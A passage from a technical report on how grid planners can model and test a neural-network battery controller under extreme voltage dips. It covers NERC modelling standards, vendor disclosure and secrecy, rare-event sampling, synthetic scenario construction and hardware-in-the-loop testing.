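Clause 10 of IEEE 2800-2022, the IEEE's standard for inverter-based plants on transmission grids, similarly covers the modelling data that an owner provides to the grid company, including models for EMT studies. The standard is voluntary until a grid company or regulator adopts it, for instance by writing clause 10 into its connection requirements.

Australia asks for more openness about smooth-wave models. Its electricity rules call for generators above a size threshold to give the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) the models' unencrypted source code, in a form set out in AEMO's model guidelines. AEMO can pass a secured version to others who need to run studies, without revealing the code. EMT models, which are closer to the real product, usually arrive compiled, so the modeller can't read their code. A neural network that acts during a deep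 voltage dip is likely to be in the compiled model.

### Gaps for a learned controller

An owner could comply fully with MOD-026-2 without showing that the simulated battery plant trips when the real one does. In the smooth-wave model, the standard requires owners to verify protection functions and limiters but not to validate them. The owner must only confirm from the settings documents that the plant trips when voltage falls below, say, 0.50 of nominal. The factory test of a single inverter could supply the missing evidence, but NERC notes that the standard deliberately does not specify the test procedures, so the test may not include a dip to 0.40.

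Verification also focuses on the site-specific settings that an owner can confirm, such as limiter thresholds. The neural network's weights are the same at all forty plants, and no owner can judge from design documents whether they are "representative". An owner could confirm every setting around the network without learning anything about what it does at 0.40.

Software updates can also leave the planner with an outdated model. Owners have 180 days, or longer by agreement with the planner, to supply a new model after a modification that changes the plant's dynamic performance. If the vendor retrains the network every 90 days, the model of an update installed on day 0 is due on day 180, by which time the vendor has installed two more updates. The planner can therefore remain two versions behind even if the owner meets every deadline.

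The owner may also not notice that the plant's performance has changed. In the two-network calculation, retraining could change c from 2 to −4 without altering any command at voltages of 0.90 or more. A vendor who compared the versions only in that range would report no change in good faith. A planner could guard against this by requiring a new model after every change to the weights, even when the vendor believes the change has no effect.

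### The dispute over older plants

The EMT requirement has an exemption that six grid operators asked FERC to remove. It covers legacy plants, meaning those that began commercial operation before the standard takes effect, if the original manufacturer no longer supports an EMT model for them. ERCOT, PJM, ISO New England, the Midcontinent and New York operators and the Southwest Power Pool supported the rest of the standard. FERC sets out their objections to this part:

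- The definition of legacy includes plants that are still going through the connection process.
- The exemption moves the job of obtaining a model from owners to planners, who have neither the knowledge of the equipment nor access to it.
- Without EMT models, planners cannot accurately assess grids with large numbers of inverters.
- Manufacturers lose a reason to maintain their models for the life of a plant, and owners lose leverage to make them.

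NERC replied that, without the manufacturer's help, an owner could build a model only through extensive and costly tests. It also repeated its objection to stressing working plants. Planners could instead use a generic EMT model with parameters borrowed from similar plants. NERC expected the number of exempt plants to shrink as new plants arrived with models.

FERC sided with NERC and was not persuaded that the operators had shown a significant risk to reliability. It noted that owners must document any lack of manufacturer support, and that plants must provide a model when needed if the manufacturer still supports one. A company applying to connect a new inverter-based plant must still supply a validated EMT model if the grid operator's connection study uses one.

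For conventional equipment the decision is defensible, since a generic model with sensible parameters is better than none and the exempt group should be small. The operators' case would be much stronger for learned controllers. Parameters borrowed from a similar plant work for a neural network only if both plants run the same weights, in which case the planner has a copy of the controller.

The definition of legacy also depends on when a plant opened. A plant that opened in 2020 and later received a neural-network controller would still count as legacy, so its exemption would depend on whether the manufacturer supported a model. The operators' point about incentives also applies here, because all forty battery plants rely on one vendor. If that vendor stopped supporting its model, the grid would lose model support for 2,000 MW at once.

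### Data centres

Customers' equipment can behave as unexpectedly as a power plant, as data centres in Virginia did in 2024. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers' electricity demand* reports that NERC evaluated 33,282 MW of operating data-centre demand and found that grid modelling tools could not predict how about 25,504 MW of it, or 77%, would behave in a disturbance. According to the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG, 2026), NERC's May 2026 alert recommended that grid companies model computing equipment separately from motors, collect specific data for modelling, and set up a process for detailed models.

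On 16 July 2026, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) directed NERC to file standards for data centres and other computational loads, and rules for registering their owners, by 31 December. NERC must also submit a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. The directive contains no modelling rule. Meier's *NERC Computational Load Update* (2026) reports that six days after the directive, about 3,800 MW of data-centre demand dropped off Dominion's system following a fault that cleared as expected.

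The modelling duties are in CLO-001-1, one of three new standards that NERC's *Standards Announcement Project 2026-02 Computational Loads* (2026) opened for comment in August. Meier, an engineer at ERCOT, summarised the drafts. Owners would have to supply the following, at a minimum:

- the settings and capabilities that govern tripping, ride-through and recovery after a disturbance
- the amount or share of computing equipment on the site
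- the expected use or behaviour of that equipment

Owners would update the data at least every 13 months, after commissioning, and after any change the planning coordinator has defined as significant. They would document that the model's site-specific settings match the equipment. Under these drafts, a planner could obtain a rule that moves a site to backup power after three dips in a minute, because that rule is a setting that governs tripping. For software that changes often, the 13-month limit and the planner's power to define a significant change improve on MOD-026-2.

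The drafts require verification but not validation. Meier lists validation of data-centre models as a subject for a later proposal. A slide from WECC (2026), which oversees grid reliability in western North America, lists EMT modelling and dynamic model validation under a heading for a second phase, with a question mark. Meier also leaves cooling load to the later work on ride-through, although data centres have used learned controllers longest for cooling.

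The industry approved the standards in a final ballot in October. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) gives the threshold as 50 MW or more at 100 kV or above, and notes that NERC's board and federal regulators still had to approve the standards. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November. The filed wording may differ from the August drafts, and FERC can still send the proposal back.

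### What else to ask about a learned controller

An encrypted model gives the right response only if the modeller feeds it the right inputs and knows which software it represents. The vendor should therefore also disclose the ranges covered by the learned controller's training data, the limits and scaling of its inputs, its response to readings beyond those limits, its fallback logic, the software version, and the update policy.

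Input scaling can determine how the controller responds to an extreme voltage. Suppose the software converts each voltage into x = (v − 1.00)/0.05 before it reaches the network, so that the training range of 0.90 to 1.10 becomes −2 to 2. A dip to 0.40 gives x = −12. If the software cuts off every value beyond ±2, the network receives −2 and responds as though the voltage were 0.90. With c = −4, the battery stays at full discharge with this limit and swings to full charge without it. However, the limit also prevents the network from distinguishing a shallow dip from a severe one, so it may keep commanding full power when the grid needs voltage support.

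If fallback logic hands control from the network to a simple formula whenever the voltage falls below 0.70, the modeller mostly needs to validate the formula at 0.40, not the network. The handover still needs checking. Suppose the network acts every 10 milliseconds and stores the last ten readings, and the software takes 20 milliseconds to confirm a dip. The network then controls the battery for the first 20 milliseconds of the dip. If it keeps recording while the formula is in control, a 150-millisecond dip fills its memory, and for 100 milliseconds after the voltage recovers it acts partly on readings from the dip.

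No American grid standard requires everything on the list. The European Union's AI Act comes closer because it requires documentation from providers of high-risk AI systems. Its duties for critical infrastructure are now due to apply from December 2027.

| Item | What it tells the modeller about the dip | MOD-026-2 | EU AI Act, if the controller is high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data ranges | Where the network starts to extrapolate | No requirement | Technical file describes the training data |
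| Input limits and scaling | Which voltage the network receives | Only limits that are also plant settings | Instructions specify input data, where appropriate |
| Behaviour beyond the limits | Whether the controller freezes, trips or carries on | Limiters and trip functions in the model | Instructions cover known conditions that affect performance |
| Fallback logic | Which controller acts, and when | Only what the planner's model requirements cover | Robustness measures may include backup plans |
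| Software version | Whether the model matches the plant | Model must reflect equipment in service | Technical file identifies the version |
| Update policy | How long the evidence stays relevant | New model after a change in dynamic performance | Documents describe planned changes and updates |

It is unclear whether the European column would apply to the battery controller. The Act classes an AI system as high-risk when its maker intends it as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Its preamble describes such components as protecting the infrastructure without being necessary for it to function. A network that decides when to disconnect a battery for safety might fit that description. A network that runs the battery at every moment might not, because the battery can't function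 without it. But it might still qualify, because the Act's definition of a safety component also includes components whose failure endangers people or property.

Even if the controller counts as high-risk, the grid operator isn't automatically entitled to see the documents. The vendor gives instructions for use to whoever operates the controller, in this case the plant's owner, and shows the full technical file to the authorities when they ask. But a vendor who sells in Europe may already have to document most of the items on the list. An American planner could require the same pages as a condition of connection, which would take the vendor little extra work.

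### Secrecy and ways round it

Vendors have legitimate reasons to withhold their code. Control software helps distinguish one inverter from another, and a competitor who obtained the weights could copy the results of years of training in minutes. An attacker with the weights of a network that runs forty plants could search on a laptop for the combination of readings that makes it swing to full charge, and then try to feed the plants false measurements. Vendors also worry about liability if a planner misuses a model, and about the cost of supporting old versions for decades.

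The commercial reason applies mainly to publishing the material or sharing it with competitors, and much less to sharing it with a grid operator bound by a confidentiality agreement. The security reason is stronger, but it is also a reason to have someone independent run the same search before an attacker does.

Under an escrow agreement, the vendor deposits the code, the weights and the tools needed to build them with a third party, which releases them if the vendor fails or stops support. Escrow would have addressed much of the grid operators' concern about legacy plants. It does not help an operator who has to decide tonight, unless the agreement also allows release for a safety study. The deposit also soon becomes useless if the vendor doesn't update it with each new version.

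In a confidential review, an independent laboratory inspects the code and weights and answers a fixed list of questions, such as whether any voltage between 0.40 and 0.90 can make the battery charge. The planner gets the answers without seeing the network but has to trust the laboratory, and the review covers only the version the laboratory inspected.

The vendor can also keep the software on its own computers and let the planner's simulation send it readings and receive commands. If the controller acts every 10 milliseconds, a three-second simulation needs 300 exchanges. If each exchange takes 50 milliseconds, they add 15 seconds to a run and about four hours to a thousand runs. This is practical, although the vendor sees every case the planner tries and could tune the next version to pass them.

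For the battery decision, a planner should at least require an encrypted model compiled from the installed code, along with the six disclosures and a fingerprint of the weights. A confidential review is worth adding when a single neural network controls more power than the grid can safely lose, as it does here. Hardware tests would then be needed to check whether the encrypted model matches a real inverter at 0.40.

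### Fitting a model to measured responses

When a vendor supplies nothing usable, the modeller can record how the plant responds to changes in voltage and fit a formula or a second neural network to those responses. One advantage over a vendor's model is that the measurements come from the plant as installed, including any wrong settings, whereas some of the models at Odessa contained settings that did not match the equipment.

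The weakness is that a fitted model is supported only by the range in which someone took measurements. Suppose a plant supports the voltage by feeding in reactive current, and recorders capture dips to 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. The measured currents, as fractions of the plant's rating, are 0.075, 0.150, 0.225 and 0.300. The formula

I = 1.5 × (1 − v)

fits them exactly, and at 0.40 it gives 0.90. If each measurement has a typical error of 0.02, the usual statistical calculation puts a range of about ±0.09 around that prediction, so the modeller might report a current between 0.81 and 0.99.

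If the plant's software stopped the current below 0.50, the four measurements would be the same, but the current at 0.40 would be zero. The range of ±0.09 allows for errors in the slope of the line but assumes that the line continues. More measurements at the same four depths would narrow the range without making the prediction more reliable.

NERC says nobody can confidently extrapolate an inverter's response to a large disturbance from small staged tests, because that response depends on programmable control and protection functions that differ between manufacturers. Small tests are often all that an owner can safely run on a working plant. Fitting a neural network instead of a straight line makes matters worse, because both the network in the plant and the one that imitates it may then behave unpredictably outside their data.

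A fitted model is still useful for the mild dips that the records cover, where it can reveal errors in the vendor's model. For a dip to 0.40, the modeller should use the fitted model's response only as one of the possible behaviours in the input-coverage check.

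## Constructing extreme scenarios that have not happened

Even an exact copy of the battery controller needs inputs. No recording contains a voltage dip to 0.40, so the modeller has to construct one by specifying its depth, its duration, the shift in the timing of the voltage wave, and the state of the grid when the dip begins. Methods for building such a synthetic scenario differ in how closely they tie it to evidence, and only some give it a probability.

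### Intensifying a recorded event

The quickest method is to scale up a recording. For example, tripling the voltage loss in a recorded dip to 0.80 of normal gives a dip to 0.40. But a deeper dip usually also shifts the voltage wave's timing more and recovers more slowly, because motors slow down and then draw extra current. Scaling only the depth may therefore produce a disturbance that no short circuit could cause.

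Climate scientists avoid this problem with a method called ensemble boosting, which lets a simulator do the intensifying:

1. Pick an extreme event, such as a heat wave in a climate simulation.
2. Return to the simulator's state some days before the peak.
3. Make many copies of that state, each with a tiny random change.
4. Run every copy forward and keep those in which the event becomes more severe.

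In ensemble boosting, each copy of the simulation obeys the simulator's equations throughout, so its temperature, pressure and wind remain consistent with each other. *Bringing statistics to storylines* (Finkel, 2024) points out that ensemble boosting produces physically plausible storylines but not their statistics. Boosting can show that a hotter heat wave is possible in the model, but not how often to expect one.

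A grid modeller can similarly start from a simulation that reproduces a recorded dip and move the short circuit closer to the plants. The main weakness is that the new event resembles the old one. Intensifying the first Odessa disturbance would make more solar plants lose synchronization, but would never introduce data centres that count voltage dips.

### Combining recorded events that never coincided

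A modeller can construct an extreme scenario by joining two or more recorded events in time or place, adjusting the conditions where they meet, and simulating the combination. The US Geological Survey's ARkStorm scenario (2011), written for emergency planning, joined a storm that hit southern California in January 1969 to one that hit the north of the state in February 1986. Its scientists ran the two back to back in a weather model. The combination was plausible because California had suffered a comparable series of storms in the winter of 1861–62.

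For the battery grid, the modeller could take a short circuit recorded one spring and simulate it on an August evening when all forty plants were at full discharge, or simulate three faults from different years in the same minute.

A combination can also be too extreme to be useful. When FERC, the US regulator, was writing rules on extreme weather, the utility Entergy warned that overlapping the events of neighbouring regions could produce scenarios with heat or cold over areas much larger than such weather is likely to cover (*Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements for Extreme Weather*, 2023). But real extreme weather can also be very widespread. A cold spell in December 1983 brought one of the ten coldest three-day averages on record to ten zones of the United States.

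Multiplying the probabilities of two conditions gives the probability of their combination only if they are independent. Suppose a dip to 0.40 happens once in 20 years and the plants are at full discharge 10% of the time. If the two are independent, they coincide once in 200 years. But hot evenings bring both high demand and thunderstorms. If half of these dips happen during full discharge, the two coincide once in 40 years.

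### Deriving conditions from a physical model

The modeller can also start from the hazard, choose how severe it is, use physics to calculate the conditions the equipment would experience at each site, and feed those conditions into the grid simulation.

The US standard for geomagnetic storms, TPL-007, uses a benchmark event that FERC directed NERC to develop in 2013. A solar storm disturbs the earth's magnetic field, which creates an electric field along the ground and drives unwanted currents through transformers. The benchmark takes the time pattern of the March 1989 storm, which blacked out Quebec, and scales it to a peak of 8 volts per kilometre, a level meant to occur about once a century. Planners then adjust the peak for their latitude and local rock. At 50 degrees of geomagnetic latitude, the latitude factor is about 0.3, which gives 2.4 volts per kilometre on the kind of ground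 the benchmark assumes. The benchmark therefore also contains an intensified recording, but physical formulas determine the field strength at each site.

For a battery plant, the hazard is a short circuit on the line that feeds it. Suppose the rest of the grid opposes the flow of current as much as 3 km of that line would. The voltage left at the plant during a short circuit d kilometres away is then

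v = d / (d + 3)

A fault 12 km away leaves 0.80 of normal voltage, and a fault 2 km away leaves 0.40. The formula follows from circuit law, so it holds even if no fault has ever happened at 2 km. It also helps estimate how often deep dips occur. If lightning strikes evenly along the line, one in six faults that cause a dip below 0.80 will cause a dip below 0.40.

Written with complex numbers, the formula also gives the phase jump, the sudden shift in the timing of the voltage wave. The jump depends on the difference between the impedance angle of the line and that of the grid behind it, where the angle reflects the mix of resistance and reactance. If the angles differ by 30 degrees, the phase jump is about 6 degrees for a dip to 0.80 and 18 degrees for a dip to 0.40.

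The result is still limited by the choice of hazard. The formula assumes only one solid short circuit. It does not predict how long the protection will take to disconnect the fault, and it leaves out hazards that have no equation, such as a faulty software update.

### Sampling the rare paths of a simulator

If the simulator contains random failures, the modeller can let it find the extreme cases. Ordinary random runs are wasteful for this, because nearly all of them end without a cascade. Importance sampling makes failures artificially common and then corrects for the exaggeration. The estimate of the probability of a cascade is

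p̂ = (1/N) × Σ I(xᵢ) × f(xᵢ) / g(xᵢ)

where N is the number of runs and xᵢ is the sequence of events in run i. I(xᵢ) is 1 if the run ends in a cascade and 0 if it does not, f(xᵢ) is the probability of that sequence in the original simulator, and g(xᵢ) is its probability in the exaggerated one. The ratio f/g is the run's weight.

Suppose a cascade happens only if three relays all fail, and each fails independently with probability 0.01. The probability of a cascade is then one in a million. The modeller raises each relay's failure probability to 0.5, so that all three fail in one run out of eight. Each of those runs has a weight of (0.01/0.5)³ = 0.000008. Out of 1,000 runs about 125 end in a cascade, and the estimate is

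125 × 0.000008 / 1,000 = 0.000001

with a standard error of about 8%. Ordinary sampling would need about 143 million runs for the same precision.

A cascade unfolds in stages, so the modeller can change the probabilities at each stage and multiply together the ratios of the original probabilities to the changed ones. *Towards High-Efficiency Cascading Outage Simulation and Analysis in Power Systems* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2016) does this by treating a cascade as a Markov chain, in which the chances of the next outage depend only on the current state. In the paper's numerical experiments, the method needed significantly fewer simulations than ordinary sampling and gave less variable estimates.

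Importance sampling can fail without warning if the modeller raises the probability of the wrong failures. Suppose the cascade can also start when a single transformer fails, with probability one in 100,000, and the modeller leaves that probability unchanged. About 99% of batches of 1,000 runs will contain no transformer failure. Those batches will still give an estimate of about one in a million, with an estimated error of 8%, although the cascade's true probability in this simulator is eleven in a million.

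f itself can also be wrong. If a shared software fault makes all three relays fail together once in every 1,000 disturbances, the real probability is about 1,000 times the estimate. More runs would not reveal this, because the method estimates the probability in the simulator, which assumes that the relays fail independently. Such a mistake is easy to make with identical learned controllers.

**Splitting.** Splitting leaves the probabilities alone and copies the promising runs. Suppose 1,000 runs start from a stressed grid and 100 of them lose at least 300 MW. The modeller saves those 100 states and starts 1,000 new runs from them, of which 80 lose 600 MW. Another 1,000 runs start from these 80 states, and 50 lose 1,200 MW. The estimated probability of losing 1,200 MW is

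0.10 × 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.0004

The modeller has 50 examples of the large loss to study, whereas 3,000 ordinary runs would have produced about one. *Splitting method for speedy simulation of cascading blackouts* (Kim, Bucklew and Dobson, 2013) tested splitting on a blackout simulation and found that it could quickly compute the probabilities of very large blackouts.

Splitting works only if copies of the same state go on to behave differently. Finkel found that in sudden, brief weather extremes, slightly altered copies do not have time to diverge before the event is over. Splitting earlier and rejecting some of the copies made sampling about ten times more efficient than direct simulation in Lorenz-96, a toy model of the atmosphere. *Rare event sampling for moving targets* (2025) applies a similar method to heat and daily rainfall in a global climate model.

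Splitting is even harder to apply to a voltage dip that lasts 150 milliseconds. The controllers follow fixed rules, so copies of the simulation made at the start of the dip would all respond almost identically. Splitting is better suited to the slow stage of a cascade, when lines overload over several minutes, than to the battery plants' first response.

All these probabilities also depend on the simulator's assumptions about randomness. *A Kinetic Monte Carlo Approach for Simulating Cascading Transmission Line Failure* (Roth, Barajas-Solano and colleagues) models a grid at a fixed operating point with small random fluctuations in demand and generation, and a line fails when the fluctuations push it past its limit. In models of this kind, the failure rate is roughly proportional to exp(−E/τ), where E is the energy needed to reach the limit and τ is the strength of the fluctuations. If E is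 ten times the true τ, underestimating τ by a fifth makes the computed failure rate about twelve times too low. Because the model includes only small fluctuations, it also can't be used to estimate how often short circuits will occur.

### The heat and cold that US planners must study

American regulators now require planners to study extreme heat and cold. FERC's Order 896, issued in June 2023, directed NERC to write the standard. FERC cited at least seven major events since 2011, all of which led to some customers being deliberately disconnected, and an expert consensus that past weather no longer represents future conditions.

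The resulting standard is TPL-008-1, or NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements for Extreme Temperature Events*. At least once every five calendar years, the planners in each of its zones must agree on one heat event and one cold event. They then build a model of the future grid under each, simulate the loss of equipment, and check for instability and cascades. An event qualifies if:

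- the planners selected it from at least 40 years of temperature data, ending no more than five years before the selection
- it is one of the 20 most extreme in the zone, ranked by the three-day average of daily highs (for heat) or lows (for cold)

These criteria allow quite mild events. If the 20 ranked events are separate hot spells in 40 years of data, heat as severe as the mildest one occurs about every two years.

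Planners can take extreme weather events from NERC's library. *ERO Enterprise Process for TPL-008-1 Benchmark Weather Event Development and Maintenance* (2024) describes how NERC chose them. Analysts ranked three-day average temperatures from 1980 to 2022 and looked for dates when several zones had extreme temperatures. They recommended cold spells from 1989, 1990 and 1994 and heat waves from 2006, 2012 and 2021. For Texas, the cold event is from December 1989, not the freeze of February 2021. The ranking used only temperature, not wind or humidity.

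All of these events come from historical weather, although the dataset NERC used also contains projections up to 2099. When FERC (2025) approved the standard in February 2025, it said it expected NERC to extend the library to future projections. According to NERC's *TPL-008-1 Benchmark Temperature Events* (2025), planners who disagree with the library may develop their own events, but those must meet the same criteria. Which events qualify also depends on the definition used, and *Heat wave and cold snap event library under various technical choices* (Wan, Burleyson and Voisin, 2025) lists events from 1980 to 2024 under several definitions.

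The scenario does go beyond the record in another way, by applying past weather to a future grid with new demand and new power plants. Planners must also run a sensitivity case that changes generation, demand or power transfers. But their obligation to act weakens as the cases become more severe. They must fix problems that appear in the main case with all equipment working or after the loss of a single component. If a cascade follows the loss of two circuits on the same towers, or appears only in the sensitivity case, they need only evaluate and document possible actions.

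The standard took effect on 1 April 2026, but so far planners have only had to divide responsibilities. NERC's *Implementation Plan Project 2023-07 Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements for Extreme Weather* (2024) gives them until April 2028 to choose events and build the cases, and until April 2030 to complete the first assessment. Kang (2025), in *Reliability Standard TPL-008-1*, says ERCOT plans to finish its first study by December 2029. In Ontario, each deadline falls three months later.

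TPL-008-1 would do little to settle the battery decision. Its simulated faults clear normally unless the standard specifies otherwise, so they would not usually include a dip that lasts 150 milliseconds because slower protection had to act. The standard also requires planners to simulate the disconnection of everything that protection and controls "are expected to automatically disconnect", but nobody knows what to expect from a learned controller in a deep dip. The heat cases are more relevant to learned cooling controllers in data centres, since a heat wave could push their inputs beyond their training data. A planner would then need to model the cooling system's response as well as its demand.

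### Scenarios from generative models

A generative model can be trained on recorded data, such as weather maps, demand curves or recordings of faults, to produce artificial examples that resemble the data. Once trained, it can produce thousands of scenarios in the time a physical simulator needs for a few. *Rare event sampling for moving targets* describes combining such models with rare-event sampling as "the alluring possibility of generating abundant extreme events at will", but this is a hope for future work.

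The modeller needs artificial extremes because the records contain none, but the generative model can learn only from those records. Suppose it learns from dips that lose 5% of the voltage on average and never more than 20%. If it assumes an exponential distribution of depths, about one in 3,000 of the dips it generates below 0.80 will go below 0.40. If it assumes a bell curve with the same average, practically none will. The circuit calculation gave one in six. None of these figures can be checked against the records, and the depths of the generated dips depend on which curve the programmer chose.

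A neural network makes this choice less visible but does not remove it. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained one version of the forecasting model FourCastNet on all the data and another on the same data without tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5. Both were about equally accurate on global weather, but the second could not accurately forecast category 5 storms. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model kept some skill there, which suggests that it had learned from storms elsewhere. The study covered cyclone forecasts, so applying its result to generated faults is an inference, but generative models also learn from examples.

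This experiment is a held-out test that a grid modeller can copy. The modeller removes all dips below 0.85 from the training data, generates new dips, and checks whether those between 0.80 and 0.85 match the real ones in number and shape. A model that fails should not be used to generate deeper dips. The test covers an extrapolation of only 0.05, whereas generating a dip to 0.40 from a record that stops at 0.80 requires an extrapolation of 0.40.

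Physical consistency is the other main check. The modeller can test whether each generated scenario satisfies the circuit laws, whether the phase jump fits the depth of the voltage dip, and whether demand fits the temperature. These tests remove impossible scenarios but do not show how common the remaining ones are.

The test scenarios must also come from a different source than the controller's training data. If the vendor trained the network on dips from one scenario generator and the planner tests it on dips from the same one, a good result shows only that the network learned its training data. The training and test dips could both differ from real dips in the same way.

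### Choosing among 57,600 cases

Without a reliable probability for each dip, the modeller can simply try many combinations. For the battery plants, four quantities might matter:

| Quantity | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage during the dip | 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 | 5 |
| Duration | 50, 100, 150, 250 milliseconds | 4 |
| Phase jump | 0, 10, 20, 30 degrees | 4 |
| Operating state | full discharge, idle, full charge | 3 |

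That makes 5 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 240 cases. A controller that stores earlier readings may respond differently to a second dip, and there are 240 × 240 = 57,600 sequences of two dips.

Detailed simulation is slow. GMLC's *Extreme Event Modeling* (2017), a fact sheet from a consortium of US national laboratories, put the industry's cascade simulators at 10 to 100 times slower than real time. At 100 times slower, three seconds of grid behaviour take five minutes to compute, so the 240 single dips take 20 hours and the 57,600 sequences take 200 days. Fifty computers would cut the 200 days to four, but the modeller would have to repeat the work after every software update.

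The operating state needs setting only once per sequence, because the plants cannot go from full discharge to idle between two dips a second apart unless the controller causes the change. That leaves 80 × 80 × 3 = 19,200 sequences, which would take 67 days to simulate. Some combinations are also unlikely according to the circuit calculation, such as a 30-degree phase jump with a dip to 0.80. The modeller should give these low priority but keep them, because a line that disconnects at the same moment can add to the jump.

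Pairwise testing, a shortcut software testers often use, can cover every pair of values in the table, for example every voltage with every duration, in as few as 20 well-chosen runs. But if the plants trip only when three values coincide, such as 0.40, a 30-degree jump and full discharge, those 20 runs may well miss the combination.

Choosing values at random can be better than choosing them from a fixed list. The five voltages in the table would miss the fault between 0.43 and 0.44 imagined earlier. For the same computing time, the modeller could instead draw each voltage at random between 0.40 and 0.80. Each run would then have a 2.5% chance of landing in the faulty range, and 240 runs would have a 99.8% chance of finding the fault at least once. If the fault appears in only one operating state, the chance is still about 87%.

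If the modeller has an exact copy of the controller, the fastest way to cover sequences is to run the copy alone. If one case takes a tenth of a second, all 57,600 take 96 minutes. The modeller then runs the full simulation for any sequence in which the command jumps, reverses or approaches a trip threshold, and 300 of those would take 25 hours. When the controller runs alone, it cannot affect the voltage it receives, so this screening misses problems that arise from interaction between plants. The modeller should therefore add some random sequences to the 300. The same short list can later be used for tests on real equipment, where each case costs far more.

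Simulating sequences of two voltage dips would not have revealed the behaviour of the data centres in Virginia, which moved to backup power after three dips within a minute. Even with a fixed operating state, there are 1.5 million sequences of three, which would take more than 14 years of computing. It is much easier to ask the vendor whether the software counts dips.

### Scenarios with and without a probability

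Importance sampling and splitting estimate probabilities, but only within the simulator. Intensified events, combined events and the cases in the table are what-if scenarios. They support statements such as "if the voltage falls to 0.40 during full discharge, the simulation predicts a loss of 1,550 MW", but not estimates of how likely that loss is.

When there are many cases, it is easy to mistake the share of runs that fail for the probability of a cascade. Suppose 36 of the 240 runs lose more than 1,200 MW, all of them at 0.40. That 15% depends on which cases the modeller put in the table, so it is not the plants' chance of starting a cascade. Adding five milder voltages would double the number of runs to 480 and halve the figure to 7.5%, although the grid would be no safer.

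The opposite mistake is to treat a set of runs with no cascades as a statistical sample. If none of the 240 runs starts a cascade, the formula used earlier for recorded dips gives an upper limit of 1.2% on the probability of one. The formula is valid only if the runs are random draws from the dips that will occur, but the modeller chose them from a table. Drawing the voltages at random between 0.40 and 0.80 does not fix this, because real dips are not spread evenly over that range.

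To turn a what-if scenario into a risk, the modeller needs a separate estimate of how often its conditions occur. This can come from a hazard model, such as one that gives the rate of lightning strikes within 2 km of the plant, or from experts who state their probabilities under a fixed protocol. If a dip to 0.40 during full discharge happens once in 40 years and always trips the plants, the risk of a cascade from this cause is about 2.5% a year. An error in the frequency causes a proportional error in the risk, so the modeller should report the frequency and the risk separately.

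Some decisions don't depend on how likely a scenario is. The standard planning rule that a grid must withstand the loss of any one major component applies however unlikely that loss is. An operator could similarly require that no single short circuit near the plants start a cascade. One simulated cascade from such a short circuit would then be enough to justify the 1,200 MW cap, provided that the scenario is physically possible and the modeller trusts the controller model used in it.

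## Testing the real controller against a simulated extreme

The methods so far all use a model of the controller, even if the model is an exact copy of its software. A laboratory can instead connect the real controller, or a whole inverter, to a simulated grid whose voltage falls to 0.40. Engineers call this a hardware-in-the-loop test. The equipment responds as it would in the field, and no customer can lose power.

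### Testing the controller alone

In a controller hardware-in-the-loop test, only the controller is real. ESIG's *Importance of In-The-Loop Testing for Model Validation* (2025) explains the arrangement, which works as follows:

1. A real-time simulator computes the voltages and currents on a simulated grid. It must finish each time step within the time that the step represents, so with steps of 50 microseconds it has 50 microseconds to solve the whole network.
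2. The simulator converts the results into the signals that a plant's sensors would produce, such as a voltage of up to 10 volts on a wire.
3. The controller reads the signals and sends back switching commands, a new setting or a trip.
4. The simulator applies the command to its simulated inverter and computes the next step.

In a closed-loop test, the controller's response changes the next voltage it measures. Feeding a recorded voltage dip into the controller can't reproduce this. *Consideration of Control-Loop Interaction in Transient Stability of Grid-Following Inverters* (2026) uses a closed-loop set-up in which the simulator represents a 1 MVA inverter in steps as short as 200 nanoseconds and a separate chip runs the control code.

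These tests catch timing faults. The software runs with perfect timing on an office computer, but the processor in the plant has limited computing time and is interrupted. Ashok (2025), in *Leveraging Hardware-in-the-Loop (HIL) Testing to Improve Model Fidelity and Accuracy*, lists problems that engineers found in a real plant's controls before the plant opened, including power meters that took 30 to 200 milliseconds to report. With a 200-millisecond delay, a report of the 150-millisecond dip in the battery example would reach the plant's controller only after the dip had ended. Ashok works for OPAL-RT, which sells real-time simulators, so he has an interest in promoting these tests.

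A laboratory without the physical controller can run the vendor's compiled code in a real-time simulator. Han, Cervantes Martinez and colleagues did this in *Towards Grid Code Compliance Testing at Real-Time Speeds*, using a black-box model that contained the product's field software. They applied dips to 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.25 of normal voltage. The controller reached its limit for supporting the voltage below about 0.40, and the simulated inverter disconnected near 0.20. Running the controller in real time delayed its signals by one time step. The resulting error averaged less than 1% over several seconds, but it may have been larger during the fault itself.

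### Adding real power

A power hardware-in-the-loop test connects a complete physical inverter to a simulated grid. The simulator computes a voltage, and a power amplifier applies it to the inverter's terminals. Sensors measure the current the inverter produces, and the simulator feeds this current into the simulated grid. The test therefore includes the inverter's own sensors, electronic switches and protection.

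The main restriction is equipment size. According to ESIG, NREL (the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory) can test equipment of up to 7 MVA this way, and Germany's Fraunhofer institute up to 6 MVA. A 50 MW battery plant is too large for either. If the plant has twenty 2.5 MW inverters, a laboratory can test one and have the simulator multiply its current by 20. To represent the 31 plants that receive unseen voltages in the battery example, the simulator would multiply the current by 620. A 1% error in the measured current, or 25 kW for one inverter, would become 15.5 MW.

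### Errors from the delay and the amplifier

Signals take time to travel from the simulator through the amplifier and back. Suppose the round trip takes 100 microseconds. One cycle of a 60 Hz wave lasts 16,667 microseconds, so the delay shifts the current by 2.2 degrees relative to the voltage. If an inverter is delivering 2 MW, the simulator would register about 75 kilovars of reactive power that does not exist. At 1,000 Hz, the same delay shifts the current by 36 degrees, which can seriously distort a test of fast controls.

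Delay can also make the test unstable when the real connection would be stable. Suppose the amplifier's voltage is 1 volt too high. The equipment draws slightly more current, and one round trip later the simulator computes a slightly lower voltage. If both the simulated grid and the equipment behave like plain resistances, and the grid's resistance is r times the equipment's, the new error is r volts in the opposite direction:

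- With r = 0.2, the error shrinks to 0.2 volts, then 0.04, and soon disappears.
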